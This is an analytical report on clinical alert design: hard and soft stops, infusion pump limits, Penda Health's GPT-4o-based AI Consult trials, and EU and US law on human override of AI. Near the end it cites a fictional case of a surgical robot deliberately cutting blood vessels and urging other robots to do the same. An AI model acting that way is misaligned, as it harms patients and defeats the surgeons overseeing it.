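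Together, the two trials suggest that requiring a phone call works and asking for a reason does nothing. They don't prove it, because they involved different drugs and different comparison groups. A doctor can often replace one antibiotic with another, whereas a patient in pain may have already tried the alternatives to ibuprofen.

Both groups in the milder trial got an alert, so it tested only what the required response added, not whether warnings work. *Electronic medication alerts reduce inappropriate prescribing of warfarin with interacting drugs* summarises a 2006 study by Feldstein, Smith, Perrin and colleagues, who followed prescribing as a health care organisation added alerts that doctors could override. Orders for interacting drugs fell from 3,294 to 2,804 per 10,000 warfarin patients, or 15%. The study had no randomised control group, so something else could have caused part of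 the fall. The two results are compatible, because a warning may help a little and making the doctor answer it may add nothing.

### Reviews of hard stops and prescribing alerts

The Yale review of hard stops, *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018), also found four direct comparisons with soft stops in 32 articles. The hard stop did better in three. In the fourth, which tested reminders for doctors to renew orders for physical restraints, both kinds did better than no alert, but neither did better than the other.

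TechTarget reports that only one study directly compared hard and soft stops on an outcome of care rather than on clinicians' behaviour, and that outcome was money saved on duplicate laboratory tests. None compared rates of adverse events. The studies therefore support the claim that hard stops change behaviour more than soft stops do, but they don't show that hard stops make patients safer.

A hard stop that forbids a drug can only withhold treatment, but one that won't let a doctor continue until a missing order is complete can cause treatment to happen. The restraint reminder was a stop of this second kind. Even if stops that require an order had a good record, we would learn little from it about the risks of stops that forbid treatment, which a module would use to stop an aneurysm operation.

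Some clinicians in the review avoided hard stops. One hospital added a stop that required staff to record the purpose of chemotherapy, but staff reported avoiding the note template that contained it, and recording did not improve. Elsewhere, many staff took the fastest route through a compulsory pain assessment, even when this left inaccurate or contradictory records. Acceptance of hard stops was poor in three of the ten studies that reported on it. Where acceptance was good, the researchers often credited long preparation and quick responses to complaints, and one team thought the rarity of the stops helped.

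The more recent review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), covers 69 studies of prescribing alerts of all strengths. Prescribing improved in 58 of them (84%). It improved in 50 of the 56 studies without random assignment (89%) but in only 8 of the 13 randomised trials (62%), which are the better design. The review does not include the unsuccessful trial of the anti-inflammatory alert, which would change the result for randomised trials to 8 of 14.

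There is much less evidence about patient outcomes. The abstract gives ten studies that reported them and the main text gives eleven, of which seven found a benefit, such as fewer falls, less kidney damage or a shorter stay in intensive care. In one study, infections after heart surgery rose following an alert intended to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics, although its authors considered the rate acceptable. The Philadelphia trial is counted twice, as a success for prescribing and as a failure for patient outcomes, so its prescribing result alone would count in favour of hard stops.

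Many of the 69 studies were also weak. Only two of the 13 randomised trials concealed which group the next participant would join, and only 12 of the other 56 allowed for seasonal changes. All four studies of purely passive alerts found a benefit, but none was randomised, so they can't show that a passive notice is as good as an interruption.

*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a rapid review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reaches a similar view. It rates the evidence that such systems reduce medication errors as moderate, and the evidence that they prevent injuries from drugs as low. It also finds that researchers usually measured benefits and harms in different studies, which makes the net effect hard to estimate. The Philadelphia trial remains useful despite its size because the same researchers, in the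 same hospitals, counted both the orders the stop changed and the patients whose treatment it delayed.

### What counts as alert fatigue

Strom said warnings are generally weak because there are too many of them, telling Reuters Health that prescribers become "alert sick". Override rates seem to support him, since the lowest rate for drug safety alerts in the research cited by the 2025 review was 49%. But a high override rate is not the same as alert fatigue, and researchers have rarely explained how to distinguish the two.

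In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), Ray, Wilson and colleagues searched 22 systematic reviews for a definition that could be used to decide whether alert fatigue is present. Only one review had such a definition, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue.

Override rates are a poor measure of alert fatigue. If tired clinicians dismissed everything, they would override relevant and irrelevant alerts at about the same rate. In one study, override rates varied a good deal by type of alert. Clinicians were most often wrong to override warnings about drug interactions, though they overrode some other types more often. They may have underestimated the danger of interactions, perhaps because the alerts did not make the severity clear. Showing them fewer alerts would not correct that, and could remove some they needed.

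Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue differently, as a significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. A fall from 60% of alerts in a system's first months to 40% a year later would indicate fatigue. If the figure was 40% from the first week, the hospital should look at the alerts' relevance or wording instead. By this standard, comparing two groups cannot show whether fatigue caused the anti-inflammatory alert to fail, because the comparison does not supply a baseline.

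The measure takes more work than counting overrides because someone has to judge which responses were appropriate. Only three of the 22 reviews reported how often overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. A hospital that wants to know whether its safety module is wearing people out would need to start collecting those judgements when it installs the module, before any decline begins.

### Soft and hard limits in infusion pumps

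Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a controlled rate, show soft and hard stops on the same screen. Older pumps accepted a rate in millilitres an hour and had no information about the drug, according to *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*. A "smart" pump contains a drug library, a list of drugs with the concentrations and dose ranges that the hospital considers safe. When a nurse programs a dose outside the range, the pump alerts them.

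Suppose the library sets a soft limit of 10 milligrams an hour for a drug and a hard limit of 20. A nurse who enters 12 gets a warning, confirms the dose and starts the infusion. A nurse who means to enter 10 but types 100 is blocked, and has to correct the dose or stop using the library for that infusion. This links the trigger threshold to the cap, because the warning has a lower threshold than the block. The Boston clinicians wanted something similar, with interruptions that grow stronger as the danger increases.

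*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The pumps gave a third kind of alert, which a nurse could override, when someone changed the infusion rate by more than a set percentage in one step.

| Alert | Alerts per 100 infusions with the library | Override rate | Share of "good catches" |
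|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | No override | 68.0% |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% | 18.9% |
| Large change of rate | 20.3 | 97.8% | 13.1% |

A "good catch" here is an alert after which the nurse reprogrammed the pump. Hard limits made up about 7% of all alerts but 68% of good catches, in large part because of how the researchers counted. They treated every attempt to exceed a hard limit as a good catch, since the nurse could not continue with that dose. They could not tell whether the original dose was a mistake or would have injured anyone, so the 68% does not measure how often blocking was right.

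The figures for the weaker alerts are more informative because nurses were free to ignore those alerts. They changed the infusion after about one soft-limit alert in 16 and one rate-change alert in 46. Together, these alerts led to about 136,000 changes and 3.7 million overrides, or 27 overrides for each change. Whether the alerts are worth that many overrides depends on how many of the changes corrected real errors. The rate-change alert is the obvious one to adjust first, since nurses often raise or lower a dose deliberately as the patient responds. Souza and colleagues all work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps, and their data come from a single pump platform.

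### Ways around the drug library

A nurse can bypass a hard limit in these pumps by running the infusion in basic mode, outside the library, so the limit is not quite a veto. This is useful if the library is wrong or a patient urgently needs an unusual dose, but the nurse then loses every limit for that infusion. The hard limit can still catch a tenfold typing error after a nurse overrides a soft limit, but not after a nurse switches to basic mode to give slightly more than the hard limit allows. It would be safer to let a second nurse or a pharmacist raise the hard limit for that patient and leave the library's other checks in place.

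Nurses used basic mode, which bypasses the pump's drug library, for about 4% of the infusions that Souza and colleagues studied, but the figure varied widely and was nearly 27% in one set of data. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* (Alamer and Alanazi, 2023) describes a hospital where staff in six intensive care units always used the library while pharmacists and nurses could see, in real time, any infusion programmed outside it. In other departments, staff bypassed the library 34% of the time, partly because some limits were too tight, and the hospital revised those limits.

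Nurses may bypass the library for reasons other than disagreement with a limit. In *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, nurses ran 11% to 16% of newborns' infusions in basic mode, partly because the library did not include many of the fluids they were using. Stricter enforcement would only have delayed the missing fluids, whereas adding them to the library would bring them under its protection.

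Souza and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.02) between an institution's rate of hard-limit alerts and how often its staff used the drug library. This is weak reassurance that blocking more doses doesn't lead staff to avoid the library, because the data cover whole institutions and don't show what an individual nurse did after the pump blocked a dose. A hospital could check its pump logs for infusions that hit a hard limit and were restarted in basic mode a minute later.

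## An AI that warns clinicians in live primary care

The alerts in ordering systems and infusion pumps mostly follow fixed rules about particular drugs. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a safety module called AI Consult that checks much more. It sends the notes of each visit to a large language model, which looks for mistakes in the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment. AI Consult can interrupt clinicians, but it can't block their decisions.

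Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, work a fourth year as supervised interns, and then see patients without a doctor. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the advice helpful about half the time and rarely wrong.

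### Green, yellow and red

When a clinician moves on from a key field in the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), green means no concern and appears as a check mark. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a window that the clinician has to view before continuing. The clinician then decides whether to change anything.

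On the ladder of responses, a yellow alert is a passive notice and a red alert is a soft stop, the strongest response the module can give. The soft stop is light because the clinician has to acknowledge the alert but doesn't have to give a reason.

Penda uses written instructions to set GPT-4o's threshold for each alert colour. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reproduces these instructions. A treatment plan should get a red alert if it includes an unsafe or unnecessary drug, such as an antibiotic for a viral illness, or leaves out an essential one. A plan that includes a cough syrup of doubtful value should get only a yellow alert.

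Because the model reads the whole plan, the module can catch things the clinician left out as well as things the clinician did wrong. In one visit, a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis in a two-year-old whose blood test also showed anaemia. A red alert flagged the anaemia, and the clinician added it to the diagnosis. In another visit, the clinician removed an unnecessary antibiotic from a toddler's treatment for diarrhoea.

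Penda had to adjust the alert threshold and the timing of the checks. Early versions gave too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history, so the team made that threshold more lenient. The team had also planned to check the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Because of an early fault, acknowledging a red alert triggered another check of the unfinished notes, which could produce another red alert.

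### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not. For those without it, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. The study reports 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. The higher total probably comes from two swapped digits, since OpenAI lists 20,859 visits in the AI group and the paper lists 20,589.

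To count errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. In the main period, which began in March after a month of familiarisation, the AI group had 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). It also had 32% fewer errors in history-taking and 10% fewer in investigations.

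These reductions are relative, and the starting error rates were very high. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* suggests that the unusually high baseline and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reported reductions. The scale was also strict, as a treatment plan could get the lowest score for including any antibiotic without a documented reason.

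A bigger problem is that the physicians judged care from the notes, without seeing the patients. AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other. A clinician who gave the same treatment but recorded the reason for it could therefore have scored better. Some of the improvement in care was probably real, since the AI group also prescribed fewer inappropriate drugs, but we can't tell how much from the scores.

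Patients did not report a clear benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. The warnings also seem to have lengthened visits, which lasted a median of 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it.

Of the 18 authors, ten worked for Penda and seven for OpenAI. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians who scored the visits, and helped analyse and report the results. Both organisations had an interest in a favourable result, but random assignment and blinded scoring limited how much that interest could affect the findings.

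### Red alerts that stayed red

Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with at least one red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. At first this was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were resolving hardly more of the problems than clinicians who could not.

Penda then coached clinicians individually, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as "peer champions", and told each clinician how their left-in-red rate compared with everyone else's. The rate in the AI group fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at about 40%. The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4% in the first month to 13% in the main period. Coaching may not account for all of the improvement, because Penda had also fixed slow and unreliable alerts during the first month.

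Clinicians in the AI group also learned to avoid triggering some alerts. The share of their visits in which at least one part of the notes was rated red on its first check fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the group that saw no alerts.

The coaching gave the module more influence without changing the formal limit on its power. Clinicians could still dismiss any red alert, but doing so now counted against their score. This is useful when a clinician has been ignoring good advice, but harmful when the clinician is right. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. In such a case, the easiest way to improve the score is to follow the alert or reword the notes until it goes away.

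The physicians' scores show how often an unresolved red alert coincided with an error. They cover both groups, including the alerts that nobody saw.

| Part of the visit | Error rate if the last alert was red | If yellow | If green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Investigations | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

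The colours track the risk of an error fairly well for history, diagnosis and treatment, but barely at all for investigations. Even so, the physicians found no clinically meaningful error in 32% of the treatment plans and 54% of the diagnoses that ended in red. If red had been a veto, Penda's clinicians would have had to change many decisions that independent physicians considered acceptable. These percentages are rough because the physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error.

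### Two deaths

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven in the AI group and five in the comparison group. Two of the reports concerned deaths. In one, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician in the comparison group. The software, running in the background, had produced several red alerts that the clinician could not see, recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs.

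The other patient was an infant in the AI group with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen. Several red alerts recommended checking the child's breathing again and giving oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because this happened in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear and the software did not yet record acknowledgements.

Korom and colleagues consider both deaths potentially preventable if the clinicians had used AI Consult correctly. That is a judgement made in hindsight, and neither case shows that the patient would have lived. The deaths also give little reason to raise the cap. In the first, the clinician received no warning, and in the second, a stronger stop might have failed to appear for the same reason the warning may have failed. The review found no report in which the tool's advice had created a new danger.

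### The 2026 trial

A cluster-randomised trial designed to measure patient outcomes followed almost immediately. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine* in June, reports the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it, so each patient's group depended on which officer they saw. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025.

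The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as failures without knowing which officers had the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI Consult as without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial did not show a benefit. The 23% decrease in treatment failures that Michigan Public reports is the adjusted estimate, and the actual number of failures was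 slightly higher with the AI.

### How the adjustment reverses the result

Without adjustment, the odds ratio is about 1.08, slightly against the AI. It can fall below 1 after adjustment if the AI group saw a larger share of its patients in places where treatment fails more often. An example with two invented clinics shows how this works.

| | With the AI | Without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 75 failures in 2,500 patients (3.0%) | 60 in 1,500 (4.0%) |
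| Clinic B | 9 in 1,500 (0.6%) | 20 in 2,500 (0.8%) |
| Both | 84 in 4,000 (2.1%) | 80 in 4,000 (2.0%) |

The failure rate is a quarter lower with the AI in each clinic, but higher with the AI when the clinics are combined, because most of the AI group went to Clinic A, where failures are common. An adjusted analysis in effect compares patients within the same clinic, so it shows the benefit.

The real clinics were also unevenly divided between the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the other group, while Pipeline supplied 2% of the AI group and 13% of the other. This imbalance could plausibly explain the reversal, though Agweyu and colleagues don't discuss it. A few busy officers with unusually high failure rates could have had a similar effect, since the analysis also adjusts for differences between officers.

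The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it accounts for how patients were grouped. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial was too small to establish whether the warnings reduced failures. It was designed to detect a halving, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a warning in clinics where nearly everyone recovers anyway. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) notes that detecting modest effects on deaths and hospital admissions might take more than 100,000 patients.

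The comparison group may also have benefited from AI Consult. The trial began in the same network four days after the 2025 study ended, so some officers working without the tool may have learned from it earlier. A configuration error also gave some officers in the comparison group access to it for a time. Both would make the groups more alike.

### Better plans on paper

The panel also reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for the completeness of the notes, all statistically significant. But the researchers found no clear improvement in specific decisions, such as whether patients with a fever received the right antibiotics. Several of those comparisons involved a few hundred patients or fewer and could have missed a real improvement, but the comparison of new diagnoses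 of high blood pressure covered 5,582. As in the 2025 study, some of the higher ratings may reflect better-written notes.

The trial recorded six deaths and 27 hospital admissions, and reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. In the AI group, 14 patients died or were admitted, compared with 17 in the other group. This is reassuring about common harms, but the trial was too small to rule out rare ones. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, unlike in the 2025 study.

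OpenAI was less involved in this trial than in the 2025 study. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no role in its design, analysis or publication, although OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help to develop the tool. Korom and Kiptinness, who led the 2025 study, are also among the trial's authors and hold stock options in Penda.

### Would a stronger stop have helped?

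The limit on the AI's power was the same for every officer in the AI group, so the trial compared warnings only with no warnings. Unlike the Philadelphia warfarin trial, it didn't test a stop. It can't show whether patients would have done better if officers had needed to give a reason or get a supervisor's approval before overriding a red alert, or if red alerts had been as easy to ignore as yellow ones.

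The panel's physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel thought 716 of these responses were unjustified. Since officers rejected the advice only 232 times, at least 484 of the unjustified responses came from officers who had followed it at least in part. A hard stop might not have changed those, because an officer could satisfy it with another partial change, so the review is not clear evidence for a higher cap.

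The panel also rated 42 of the 1,000 alerts as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Because the AI can only warn, officers can dismiss bad advice, though some won't because of automation bias. A veto would have forced every officer to follow that advice.

An earlier version of AI Consult, which gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, made more serious mistakes. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits. According to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), the risk in their initial notes was fully removed in only 8.0%. The automatic alerts came later with other software changes, so comparing the versions can't isolate the effect of a more forceful warning.

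The trial also used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. A better model might catch more errors and raise fewer false alarms, which would strengthen the case for both warnings and stops. Clinicians might still be no more willing to follow its advice.

Penda could not turn its red alerts into hard stops at the present threshold. It handles more than 1,000 visits a day, and even after coaching, 20% of visits in the AI group ended with a red alert. If each alert required a senior clinician's approval, Penda would need about 200 approvals a day, or 12 to 13 per clinic, while patients waited. Before introducing hard stops, it would need to limit them to a much smaller set of dangers, such as a drug that could seriously harm a pregnant patient.

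A trial of the cap would keep the model and the threshold the same and vary only what clinicians must do after a red alert. One group would acknowledge it, another would give a reason, and a third would phone a senior colleague. Treatment failure is too rare to distinguish the groups without a very large trial, so the researchers would probably have to measure how many errors each kind of alert corrected and how long patients waited for treatment they needed.

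## Who has the final say in rules and in liability

Penda Health chose to let AI Consult warn its clinicians but not block them. Lawmakers are starting to make some of these choices for designers, by requiring that a person can overrule an AI or by forbidding the AI to refuse care on its own. But a surgeon who may lawfully ignore a warning can still be sued for ignoring it, and that risk can make her afraid to use her final say.

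### The override in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. The current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that the overseer be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, or decide not to use the system at all. The overseer must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar control that halts it in a safe state. Freezing in place would not be enough to meet the safe-state requirement if a robot were gripping a blood vessel.

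A safety module in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs an outside body's assessment before sale. The EU's July 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a safety function as one intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, which describes the Thurzos' fear module almost exactly. The maker determines the intended purpose, according to a recital in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), but it could not avoid the rules by calling the module a convenience feature, because a component also counts if its failure would endanger health.

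Simpler software may fall outside the Act. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues quote the Act's definition of AI in *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*. It covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output. One of the clearest vetoes now in use, a fixed rule that forbids sildenafil with isosorbide dinitrate, probably does not infer anything in this sense, in which case Article 14 does not apply to it.

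Article 14 does not yet bind medical devices. The amendment moved the date for AI in such products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. Systems that the Act lists by use rather than by product must comply from 2 December 2027. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* gives the same two dates for the oversight requirement. An emergency triage system may have to comply from the earlier date, since the Act's list of uses includes triage.

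The Act will apply to devices already on the market only if their makers significantly change the design after the relevant date, and Cooley reads this as allowing further sales of the same model. A hospital could therefore lawfully buy a device in 2029 whose module clinicians cannot override. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, and this may cover some public hospitals. An update that gave a warning module the power to block would probably count as a significant change, though makers may dispute that.

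The requirement could also become narrower before it takes effect. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit certain duties, possibly including Article 14, because medical device law already gives equal or better protection. In December 2025 it had proposed a much larger exemption that would have taken medical devices out of most of the Act. Parliament and the member states rejected that in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. The industry association MedTech Europe complained in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI had won an exemption and medical devices had not.

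### When the AI is right to object

The override in Article 14 applies "in any particular situation", whether or not the AI is wrong, so a surgeon could override a warning about a bleed that then happens. This is hard to avoid, because nobody knows at the time which warnings are correct. If surgeons could override only mistaken warnings, someone else would have to judge each warning first, and the surgeon would face a hard stop that requires a third party's approval to override.

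Article 14 tells the maker what to build for the people assigned to oversee the system, but it does not give the surgeon a personal right. A hospital might assign a pharmacist or a head of department instead. The maker only has to provide oversight powers "as appropriate and proportionate". A company could argue that a veto on isotretinoin for pregnant patients is proportionate, since almost nobody would have a good reason to override it.

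The wording leaves another gap for surgical robots. An overseer must be able to decide not to use the system *or* otherwise override it. If a safety filter keeps the instrument away from tissue that the surgeon needs to cut, the maker could argue that it need not let her override the filter, because she can put down the controls and finish by hand. That option would help her little during a bleed.

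Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but it does not mention the opposite mistake of dismissing a machine that is right. An override can therefore work as the law intends and still lead to a serious injury. In an example from Hashimoto and colleagues, a surgeon who has already made up her mind about the anatomy rejects an AI's correct finding that contradicts her view, and cuts the common bile duct.

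### American rules on review and refusal

US law approaches the clinician's role indirectly. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, but only if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations.
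- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software recommends only that option, provided the software meets the other conditions.

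The module in the aneurysm case analyzes scans, so it is a device no matter how clearly it explains its 7%. A module like AI Consult, which works from written notes and gives its reasons, has a better chance of exemption. Raising its cap could remove that chance, because software that locks an order does more than recommend. Urgency also counts against exemption, because a clinician with seconds to decide can't review much.

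These rules do not guarantee the clinician the final say. The FDA has reason to regulate software less when clinicians can independently review its recommendations, but a device that fails this test can still reach the market through the agency's usual review. For example, the FDA approved an insulin pump that can stop delivery while its wearer sleeps.

California's SB 1120 comes closer to a legal limit on an AI's power to block care. Since January 2025, it has barred health insurers from letting an AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. The AI may still approve requests by itself. Arizona, Maryland and Texas passed related laws in 2025.

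SB 1120 is stricter than the Thurzos' upper bound because it bars an insurer's AI from delaying care on medical grounds. The Thurzos' module may hold a treatment until a human answers, as long as a human can release it. An insurer might break the California law if its AI held a request on medical grounds for a week, even if a doctor later approved the treatment.

SB 1120 applies to insurance coverage decisions, not to a hospital's ordering screen or a surgeon's robot. It also cannot make the human reviewer think independently. A doctor who agrees with every refusal the software suggests may formally comply with the law while leaving the software with most of its power.

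### Surgeon, patient and hospital

The decision to operate depends on the patient as well as on the surgeon's authority over an AI. In the aneurysm case, the surgeon may override the module and recommend clipping, but the patient can still refuse. A patient who is willing to accept the 7% normally can't force a surgeon to operate or a hospital to unlock an order. The Thurzos write that a doctor, a patient or both should be able to override the AI, but they don't distinguish a patient's right to refuse surgery from a power to demand it.

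Hashimoto and colleagues want surgeons to explain to patients what the AI does, how the surgeon can overrule it, and what might change if the team did not use it. This conversation is harder when the surgeon intends to override a specific warning. Many patients would want to know that software had estimated the risk of a catastrophic bleed at 7%, but the figure could frighten them into refusing an operation they need. The surgeon should probably give the figure along with her reasons for disagreeing and the risk of leaving the aneurysm untreated.

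The hospital also has power over the surgeon, because it chooses the software and decides who may operate. If it requires a second neurosurgeon's approval whenever the module raises an alarm, the first surgeon faces a hard stop even if the AI's maker has built a perfect override. Article 14 gives people power over the AI's output, but the hospital could reply that its own policy is what blocks the surgeon.

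Some of the hard stops that Hashimoto and colleagues recommend restrict the AI rather than the surgeon. They want developers to build in guardrails against using a tool on the wrong patients, such as using one trained on Crohn's disease for someone with ulcerative colitis, a related bowel disease. The guardrail blocks a misleading recommendation, but the surgeon can still treat the patient. They also propose that hospitals train and certify surgeons in the use of particular AI tools, including when to override them.

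### What surgical organisations say

In their paper on a website of the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), Hashimoto and colleagues maintain that the surgeon still has the final say during an operation, whether or not an AI is helping. They are equally firm that this authority does not excuse a surgeon who falls below the usual standard of care.

In *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a companion draft on the same site, Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues propose regulating surgical AI by risk. Tools such as training simulators would get light review, real-time guidance would need clinical validation, and systems that can start irreversible actions on their own would need randomised trials. The draft still has a reviewer's comments in its margins, so it should not count as settled SAGES policy.

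Its top tier is better suited to AI that takes actions than to AI that blocks them. A safety module that can only block never starts an irreversible action, so it might be exempt from the strictest trials. But blocking can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient's aneurysm bursts during the delay. A better test would be whether the harm from a wrong intervention is reversible, whether the module acts or blocks.

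In *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, an opinion article published by the American College of Surgeons, the surgeon Jacobs (2026) warns about accountability. He asks whether the surgeon, the hospital, the manufacturer or the programmer should answer for harm, and calls for standards like those in aviation. The article carries a disclaimer that his views are not necessarily the College's. Jacobs also writes that robots have removed gallbladders autonomously, probably referring to SRT-H, the robot that clipped and cut organs from dead pigs.

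Jones and Bramstedt (2026), in *The Bot is Up!*, propose that a surgeon should always be able to control, override or stop a surgical robot and should remain ultimately accountable. They want the robot to tell the surgeon when it is uncertain, much as the Thurzos do. They give two fictional cases, one in which a robot misses a tumour while the surgeon is not involved, and another in which a robot deliberately cuts major blood vessels and encourages other robots to do the same. Neither case includes a robot that correctly objects to what the surgeon is doing, and an override meant for a rogue robot would let the surgeon overrule a correct objection just as easily.

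Congdon (2026), in *AI in the OR*, reports that surgeons take little part in decisions about these tools. She quotes a 2026 *JAMA* article that calls surgeons' engagement in governance "scattered" and notes that many surgical societies have no permanent contact with regulators, whereas technology developers are always present. Having the final say over an operation gives a surgeon less control when other people have already chosen the module's threshold, its cap and what it records.

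### Earning a higher cap

Guzman and colleagues ask for more evidence as an AI's power to act grows. Zabolotnii and colleagues make this a general rule. In their scheme, a clinical AI starts with observing and alerting, and evidence, stable behaviour and the results of human review must justify each increase in its authority. They compare clinical AI to a measuring instrument, which nobody should use in medicine before calibrating it and establishing the range in which it works.

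The same approach could set a safety module's cap. A hospital might first run the module silently and check its calibration. When the module estimates a 7% risk of bleeding, for example, about seven in 100 such patients should bleed. If the estimates prove accurate, the module could start issuing warnings. It could require a second opinion only for dangers that it had almost always judged correctly.

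There is a good case for starting with warnings, because a wrong warning usually does less harm than a wrong stop. But success at one stage doesn't prove that the next is safe, so the hospital would need to test the stop itself. A year of accurate warnings would not show how long patients wait once the module can hold an order. In Philadelphia, the danger behind the warfarin alert was well established, but the stop still delayed treatment for four people.

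Warnings can also prevent a hospital from collecting the evidence it needs to decide whether to promote the module. If a surgeon heeds a warning and cancels the operation, nobody learns whether the patient would have bled. The silent period avoids this problem because the module influences no one. After that period, a hospital could keep withholding a small random share of the less serious warnings, though it would need ethical approval and a firm rule against withholding serious ones.

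A cap should be able to fall as well as rise, because an AI's performance can drift when the patients or the clinical routine change, as Guzman and colleagues note. They also describe the FDA's predetermined change control plans, in which a maker specifies future modifications, the criteria they must meet and their expected effects. A maker could try to use such a plan to state in advance what evidence would raise or lower the cap. Turning a warning into a block might be too large a change for such a plan, and the maker would then need a new review.

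### How a warning can become a veto

A surgeon who overrides a warning leaves a record. If the patient then bleeds, the family's lawyer can show that the software predicted the danger, the surgeon saw the prediction, and she went ahead. Given the information she had, she may have been right to operate, but the log makes her decision look reckless in hindsight.

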